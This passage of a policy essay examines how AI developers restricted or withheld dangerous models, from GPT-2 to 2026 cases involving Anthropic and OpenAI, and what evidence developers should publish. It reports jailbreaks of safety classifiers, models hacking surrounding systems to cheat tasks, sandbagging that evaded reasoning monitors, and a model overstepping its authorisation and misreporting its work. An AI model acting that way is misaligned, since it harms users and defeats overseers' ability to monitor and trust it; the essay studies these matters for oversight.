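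The precedent argument applies equally to a harmless model, so it is not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. False alarms can also lead people to ignore the next warning. A developer that withholds a model partly to set an example can reduce this risk by saying so, as OpenAI partly did when it called its decision an experiment.

### Why nobody saw the feared harms

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and fraudulent messages, but had found no instance of anyone doing it. It admitted that it could not know about every threat. OpenAI published this finding on the day it released the full model, so it applied mainly to the smaller versions.

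One explanation is that GPT-2 was too weak to be useful. Propagandists had to discard its bad samples and might have found it easier to write the posts themselves. Researchers could test this by having one group write propaganda with GPT-2 and another without it, then comparing how long each group took and how many readers it convinced. If weakness was the whole explanation, misuse should have become visible as better models appeared. The studies of the 2024 elections found less harm than many people had feared, even though models had improved enormously. Perhaps propagandists could already produce convincing text and had more trouble getting people to read it.

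Alternatively, the delay may have worked. If only a lack of access had stopped people from misusing the full model, misuse should have risen after the Brown students published their copy in August or after OpenAI's release in November. If it did not rise, the delay could still have helped, but only if someone had used the time to build defences. Investigators could ask social networks what they changed in 2019 and whether those changes stopped any machine-written posts. OpenAI did not think its own detector was accurate enough to use alone.

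The harm may also have been too diffuse to notice. Thousands of people could have read machine-written posts without knowing it, and none of them would have had anything to report. Even an unreliable detector could estimate the share of machine-written posts, because it doesn't need to identify each one correctly. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. It should flag 5 per cent of posts from 2018, before GPT-2 was public. If it flagged 5.9 per cent of posts from 2020, GPT-2 probably wrote about 1 per cent of that year's posts.

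This method would miss a small campaign. If only one post in 10,000 came from GPT-2, the detector would flag 5.009 per cent of posts, and a slight change in how people write could hide the difference. Finding machine-written posts would not prove harm either, since many could be jokes or advertisements. Researchers would still need to find out who read the posts and what those readers did afterwards.

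GPT-2's weakness seems the most likely main reason for the lack of evident harm in 2019, given how much people had to select from its output. But the evidence does not rule out small or hidden harms, and the delay may have prevented some misuse during the months it lasted.

### Releasing models with safeguards

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 it announced that it would offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a reply without downloading the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this was a way to follow up on "unfinished business from GPT-2".

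The API addressed several problems that OpenAI had faced in 2019. The company could let outside researchers study GPT-3 without giving them a copy that might leak. It could forbid particular uses instead of keeping the whole model from everyone, and vet developers who wanted to build products with it. GPT-3 was also much harder to reproduce than GPT-2, because training it took over 100 times as much computing. OpenAI could also earn money from GPT-3, which it could not do with GPT-2 while withholding it. Other developers later took the same approach.

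An API also gives a developer better evidence about diffuse harm. OpenAI could not see what people did with GPT-2 after they downloaded it, but it could check whether many GPT-3 customers were generating political content, even if each request looked harmless. OpenAI still could not see who read the text after a customer posted it, or whether those readers believed it.

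## The restricted models of 2026

By 2026, AI companies ran most of their strongest models on their own computers, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, so they could decide who used each model and for what. Anthropic and OpenAI used this control several times that year to restrict models they considered dangerous, and in June a government order led Anthropic to shut down two. Most of these decisions concerned cyberattacks on the public, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved while doing ordinary work for its users.

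### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April to protect people who rely on vulnerable software. Anthropic wrote that defenders could use the model's hacking skills to repair flaws, but that attackers could also work faster if everyone had access to it.

The Project Glasswing partners, who also included Microsoft, kept access for defensive work. Anthropic described them as organisations that maintain important software infrastructure. Choosing them makes sense if the aim is to protect people who will never use the model. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital benefits as soon as it installs the update. But a hospital that depends on a small company's software gains little unless that company, or someone who checks its software, also has access to the model.

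Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require the restriction, so the company deserves some credit for acting on a danger the policy did not cover. However, nobody who had read the policy in March could have predicted the restriction, and the policy contained no test for ending it. The system card gave no end date or test either. It said Anthropic would use its findings to prepare later models and their safeguards for general release.

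People also reportedly used Mythos Preview without authorisation. Access becomes harder to secure as more organisations get it. If each of 50 partners had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 39 per cent. With 200 partners, roughly the number Anthropic had announced by June, it would be about 87 per cent. Anthropic could still close a partner's account if it noticed an intruder using it.

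On 9 June, nine weeks after the system card appeared, Anthropic released a model of this kind to the public as Claude Fable 5, alongside the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5's extra safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

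Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. This hurt users such as a programmer who wanted help finding a flaw in her own program. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which made the model less private.

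### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a rule that limits foreign access to sensitive technology. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

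The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

The government said it was acting to protect national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. It presumably wanted to protect Americans whom a cyberattack might harm.

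The order suited this danger poorly. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital's security team. It also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only trusted partners had Mythos 5. Those partners lost their newest tool for finding flaws. Officials may have chosen an export control because it took effect immediately.

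### The evidence on each side

The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials described a possible jailbreak only verbally. The jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws.

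The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic did not deny that this had happened, but argued from marginal risk that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same flaws and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If these results are right, the order could not have kept this ability from foreigners, because a Chinese company already offered it.

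These tests are better evidence than a verbal description, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a product to defend. They also don't show whether the same technique could have made Fable 5 do something more dangerous. A tester could have checked this by trying the technique on flaws that only the strongest models can exploit. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such abilities and had unlocked only routine defensive work.

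At first, Anthropic may not have been sure it was responding to the right report. In the version of its statement that Willison copied that evening, the company said it had reviewed "the report". The version now on its website refers to a report the company believes is the basis of the order. This uncertainty mattered less by the end of June, because Anthropic had spent two weeks going through the evidence with the government and Amazon.

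Anthropic also argued that if every company had to withdraw a product over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all releases of advanced models would stop. No developer can prevent every jailbreak, so this is a strong objection to a rule that treats all jailbreaks alike, but not to withdrawing a model after a severe one. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to use a transparent process set out in law.

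On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better case about this jailbreak. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but it gave outsiders no way to judge.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

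Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users soon complained that Fable 5 wouldn't answer basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code.

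Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it supports the company's claim that the original safeguards were already good. The government's decision to lift the controls is weaker evidence, since the danger could have been small from the start or the new classifier could have removed it.

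Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. These promises did not create the legal process Anthropic had asked for, so the government could still suspend another model without publishing its reasons.

The dispute did produce a proposal for judging jailbreaks more consistently. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

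- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. A jailbreak's score on that question will also fall as public models improve, even if the jailbreak remains just as useful to an attacker. Marginal risk is hard to interpret across a series of releases for the same reason, since its baseline also changes.

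### GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. This was a precaution based on preliminary tests, and OpenAI had not yet decided Astra's level.

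By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, though it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. These flaws were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended in April, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. On this test, Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

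Human experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser. Astra wrote an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. This is stronger evidence of danger than Anthropic's main Firefox test of Mythos Preview, which left out the sandbox.

OpenAI said it had to guard against both malicious users and Astra itself breaking into systems without authorisation. Either could harm people who had never used the model. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

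OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying customers. People on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan got no access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The general version would check code for security problems but refuse to write exploits. Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It did not say what would have to happen before everyone could use them.

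Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers and can close suspicious accounts, so the danger depends heavily on how well these other safeguards work.

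To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as its agents had done at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never tried.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, although it doesn't show that Astra hides anything without such instructions.

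OpenAI later expanded what it offered approved defenders. On 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws within limits that the researcher sets. Around the start of December, it began offering the model to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service through Daybreak Red, a programme with stricter approval. JPMorganChase, already a Glasswing partner, was using OpenAI's cyber models to test its own defences. OpenAI also set aside up to $25 million in credits for customers that provide essential services, at $50,000 each.

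### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched less than four weeks earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the update "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

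Suppose someone asks a model to free up space on an office computer. It deletes the backups without asking, then reports that it removed some temporary files. The user has lost the backups without knowing it, although nobody misused the model. If the model had instead entered another company's system to finish the job, the victim would have been an identifiable third party. OpenAI's decision therefore protected the model's users as well as outsiders, whereas the decisions about cyberattacks mainly protected outsiders.

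Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. A model that never tries another route when something goes wrong is safe but not very useful. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at continuing after a setback, but the same persistence can lead a model to get around a deliberate restriction.

OpenAI announced no conditions under which it would release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain's statement contained no figures, so outsiders could not tell how often the model had overstepped or how far it had fallen short. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the decision but said that regulators should also check such models. OpenAI gave up revenue by holding the model back, which is some evidence that its concern was real.

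Google also limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September. Companies sometimes start with a few customers because they are short of computing power or want to find faults, so limiting early access is not by itself a claim that a model is dangerous.

### The November releases

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. In the meantime it had paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, that the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolating a model was not enough, and that it now monitored all internal use of models with tools.

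GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI placed tighter default restrictions on its use for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's test with recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, it took control in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The restrictions made the new model less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. Only a smaller group with separate approval could get a version that refused less, through Daybreak Red.

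Outside tests showed the improvement less consistently. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that would let a malicious app read private data on a popular type of phone. But no model solved the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

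GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning it could contribute substantially to AI research. One danger is that a model could quietly corrupt the experiments or safety tests researchers use for later models. The harm would come later and might affect almost anyone, so its victims would be even harder to identify than those of a cyberattack.

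GPT-6.2 Astra had some of the same kind of problem that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. For example, a model might fail to copy some of a customer's records and not mention it. GPT-6.2 Astra also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests.

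OpenAI gave poor reporting as one of its two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better at reporting than GPT-6.1 but still worse than GPT-6 Astra, or other safeguards may have made up for the weakness. OpenAI's summary of its tests compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show which standard GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 more often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, which makes its results harder to trust.

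Anthropic loosened its public safeguards on 9 November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. The two share one underlying model, as their predecessors did. Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model. It blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

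Fewer blocks can mean better safeguards or weaker ones. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, of which 50 were malicious. A version that blocked only 450 might still catch all 50, or it might catch only 25. To show which, Anthropic would have to report how many dangerous requests each version misses. Malicious requests that get through can cause harm. Mediasat reports that hackers got a different AI tool, Cursor's programming agent, to help them attack seven companies in August by telling it that nothing they asked for was real.

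TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reports that organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic called Mythos 5.2 its best model for finding software flaws. In one internal test it found 10.2 per cent more flaws than Claude Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for everyday tasks, but the two were about equal on the company's other tests. These figures compare the models' abilities and do not measure what Opus 5.5's safeguards would let an ordinary customer do.

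### Employees who doubt that release can be safe

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Mills's sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let customers use them only indirectly, through products for fields such as science.

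Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the companies. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the models or what they had seen, though employees have good reason to remain anonymous, since they could lose their jobs. The interviews are enough to show that there is a serious debate, but not how many employees share these fears, because worried employees are more likely to speak to a journalist. An anonymous survey of everyone who works with the models would give a better estimate.

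Published evidence supports some of the account, such as METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. Mills's sources also said that advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, and OpenAI had already reported that Astra could evade monitoring when testers told it to. It is harder for outsiders to check whether the newest internal models do so without being told.

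In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes the main claim. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that Anthropic's remark that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" is a good objection to the proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Stopping training would avoid creating more models that might escape during tests, but the companies would still have to contain the ones they already have.

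The table sets out the main decisions of the year.

| Model | Stated reason | Who was at risk | Who had access | Condition for ending the restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Attackers could use its cyber abilities | People who depend on vulnerable software | Glasswing partners, for defensive work | No date or test; better safeguards for later models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June |
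| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | The government feared a jailbreak | The public, through threats to national security | Nobody outside Anthropic, then selected American organisations | None made public | A new classifier and a return on 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra (August and September) | Critical cyber abilities | People who depend on vulnerable software | Most paying customers; approved testers for advanced cyber work | Adequate safeguards for release; no stated test for full cyber access | GPT-6 Cyber for approved defenders |
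| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | It overstepped its limits and reported its work poorly | Users, and outsiders whose systems it might enter | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known | None announced | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical cyber abilities, and High ability in biology and AI research | The public, including people whom later models might harm | Paying customers; a smaller approved group for fewer cyber refusals | None announced for the cyber limits | A cyber version planned for approved customers |
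| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | High-risk abilities in cybersecurity and biology | The public | Vetted organisations | Approval through a verification programme | Fable 5.2, with safeguards, for everyone else |

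## What a developer should have to show

When a developer calls its own model dangerous, usually nobody else has tested it as thoroughly, and the developer may profit if people believe the claim. An April 2026 article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, pointed out that Anthropic had built and tested Claude Mythos Preview and stood to gain if people thought it far more brilliant than earlier models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

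### Whether a warning is marketing

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes the routine as "scare, hype, release". He notes that several people who worked on the GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic, and that two months after the panic over Mythos Preview, anyone could pay to use a version of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. As a competitor, Altman had reason to play down the warning, and OpenAI itself restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra later that year.

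Marcus adds that the world did not end, but Anthropic had restricted the model, so two months without disaster are weak evidence of what a general release would have done. A sincere developer and a cynical one might also both announce a danger, build safeguards and then release the model. To tell them apart, outsiders can look for actions that would have been expensive or risky for a company that was bluffing.

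Giving up sales is one such action, but it is hard to measure how much Anthropic gave up. It offered to pay the first $100 million of its partners' costs, which is little more than a day's revenue at $30 billion a year. Mint reports that Anthropic would later charge them five times as much as for its previous model, so Project Glasswing could also win customers. A company that is short of computing power loses less by delaying a release, because it could not have served everyone anyway.

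Google's decision to join is better evidence, because Google competes with Anthropic and had little reason to promote a rival's model. Still, a company might accept early use of a powerful tool even if it doubted the warning. The repairs that followed are more convincing. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers probably wouldn't have done this work just to give Anthropic publicity. The repairs confirm that the model found real flaws, but not that attackers would have used them to hurt anyone.

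A specific warning is also riskier for a company that is bluffing, because outsiders can later prove it wrong. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi contrasts OpenAI's general caution about GPT-2 with the specific danger that Mythos Preview would give attackers ways into every major operating system and browser.

### How far to believe a warning

Suppose developers build 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Half the developers are sincere and warn only about dangerous models, while the other half call every model dangerous. Each group builds 500 models, including 50 dangerous ones. The sincere developers issue 50 warnings, all correct, and the insincere ones issue 500, of which 50 are correct. In total, 100 of the 550 warnings are correct, so a listener who cannot tell the groups apart should give a warning about an 18 per cent chance of being right, compared with a 10 per cent chance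 that a model chosen at random is dangerous.

Now suppose that developers must give up sales when they issue a warning, and that this deters four out of five insincere warnings. That leaves 150 warnings, of which 60 (40 per cent) are correct. If outside testers confirm 90 per cent of the correct warnings and 10 per cent of the incorrect ones, 54 of the 63 confirmed warnings (86 per cent) are correct.

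The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal separates good job applicants from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to send. Giving up sales to show that a model is dangerous may not meet this condition, because a sincere developer with an excellent but dangerous model loses more revenue than a bluffer whose mediocre model few people would have bought. Outside testing is more dependable if the testers are independent, because a bluffer cannot simply pay for a result that supports its claim.

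People can also act on a warning without believing it. A hospital might install its software updates a week early because of an 18 per cent chance of danger, but the same chance would be a poor reason for a government to ban a model.

### The bird flu papers and the 90-day deadline

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu passes between people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The US government asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review the teams' two papers before the journals *Science* and *Nature* published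 them.

In December the board advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the research. It had no legal power over them, but both held off publishing, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Under the plan, certain authorised researchers would still get the full details, *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports. This was an early form of restricted access. In January 2012, flu researchers declared a pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

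The board wanted to protect statistical victims, since a pandemic could have killed anyone in the world. But secrecy could also have harmed these people, because health officials who did not know the mutations could not look for them in birds. The World Health Organization advised full publication in February, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

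In late March the board read revised versions and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. Kawaoka thought the board had come to better understand the public health benefits. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

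Nature's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that some people doubted whether the board was up to the task. Still, outsiders learned more about its decision than they usually learn about an AI company's. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that the board's members, who had not done the experiments, read the complete papers and later explained the reasons of both the majority and the minority. Nobody can withdraw a published paper the way a company can switch off a model on its own computers, so the board faced a difficulty that most AI developers avoid.

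Software security has a more routine way to limit secrecy. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline for publishing it, because otherwise the maker could leave its customers exposed indefinitely. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets the usual deadline of 90 days, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw. A maker working on a repair can ask for 14 more days, or seven in an urgent case. After the repair comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that people have time to install the repair.

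Under this system, secrecy ends by default, and anyone who wants to prolong it has to give a reason. A model differs from a single software flaw because one repair cannot make it harmless, and it can keep finding flaws as long as software contains them. Releasing every restricted model after 90 days would therefore be reckless, but a developer could promise to review the restriction after 90 days and publish the result.

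### Describing the danger

A developer should say whom it wants to protect and how the model would cause them harm. Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing open models similarly begins by identifying who would misuse a model and how. Naming the victims as well shows whether the developer's precaution addresses the danger, since a precaution often protects only one group.

A developer worried that a detailed account would teach attackers what to do can still refer to "patients in hospitals that are slow to install repairs" without identifying the software. If a harm is diffuse and the developer can't trace how it would happen, the developer can at least name the institution at risk, such as jury trials, and say what change would count as damage.

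The developer should also compare its model with what people can already use, because only the risk the model adds is a reason to withhold it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it tested eight models to show that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new. A developer that uses this test to defend a model's safety should also run it before claiming that a model is dangerous. It may not be able to test a rival's unreleased model, but it can test public models with the same tools and human help that its own model gets.

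Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests. They are concerned with claims of safety. When a model fails a test that stands in for a dangerous task, the developer tends to infer that the model could not do the real task. This is a sound inference only if three assumptions hold:

- the developer has thought of every important way the model could cause harm
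- any model able to do the dangerous task would also pass the test
- the testers got the model to do its best

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse. They see no way yet to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model might use methods no human has considered or do badly on purpose. Predicting the dangers of future models requires further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to notice them.

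A claim of danger also rests on assumptions, for example that the test resembles a real attack and that defenders could not respond in time. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 depended on propagandists being short of fluent text, but their main difficulty may have been getting people to read it. If OpenAI had stated this assumption in February 2019, researchers could have examined it while the model was still private.

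Barnett and Thiergart would halt AI development if a developer could not justify its assumptions. They think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their rule might stop most work on advanced models, and many governments would refuse to adopt it. But a government could require developers to declare their assumptions without adopting the rest of the proposal. Declaring them is a small burden, and Barnett and Thiergart would let a developer leave out anything that would alert attackers to a new method.

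Developers should publish their failures as well as their successes. Schneier on Security complained that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes", and called for a requirement that developers publish overall performance figures. Totals are much safer to publish than a list of failures, which could tell attackers which programs are still unrepaired or which defences to avoid. A developer could report how many programs the model searched, how many alerts it raised and how many of those alerts were false, without naming any program.

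Totals also help outsiders catch mistakes. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared two of Anthropic's records. One listed 421 repaired flaws and the other listed 202. Anthropic may have counted differently in each, but outsiders could ask about the gap only because it had published the records.

### Letting outsiders check

Outside testers reduce the problem of a developer evaluating its own model, but testers usually need the developer's permission. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

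The contract between the evaluator and the company can matter as much as the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause can let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing unfavourable findings. In a better arrangement it cites, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR private information and let it publish its report without their approval. Even then, METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every three months.

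Companies object that such reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses in their systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests giving the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and a shorter statement to the public. The public statement would have to include what the evaluators examined, what they concluded and the limits of that conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards currently often mention outside evaluators only in general terms.

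An outside check is of limited use if the company ignores the result. Stephen Casper and colleagues studied this problem in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation groups, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about advanced models, 179 of which met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

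The companies did not necessarily ignore 86 per cent of the risks. A company might repair a problem quietly, or announce a safeguard without saying who prompted it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell a quiet repair from no repair, so a developer should publish a reply to each serious finding, even if only to explain why it did nothing.

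Governments did not make up for the missing responses. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of 211 findings had influenced policy, and only one had led to binding action.

A 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, expressed doubt that companies' own test results would change their decisions much in practice either. Mythos Preview appears to be an exception, because Anthropic says its test results led it to restrict the model.

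### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, a duty that is worth little if the framework promises little. When they release a new advanced model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to hire any. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 frameworks to find out what each company has committed to, because new legislation increasingly bases its reporting duties on them.

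SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. In principle this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. But the law exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of the danger that developers have cited when restricting models.

In the European Union, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also promise to send regulators a report on each model before putting it on the market, and in most cases to have independent evaluators test it.

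Both systems require most of this information when a company releases a model. A developer that withholds its model completely, saying it is too dangerous for anyone to use, may owe the public almost no evidence. California requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

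### Restricting no more than necessary

In EU law, a government measure that limits people's freedom must go no further than its purpose requires. A developer could apply the same principle by choosing the least restrictive measure that works. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6 Astra, letting most paying customers use the model but not its most advanced hacking functions. By contrast, the US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off two whole models over one reported jailbreak.

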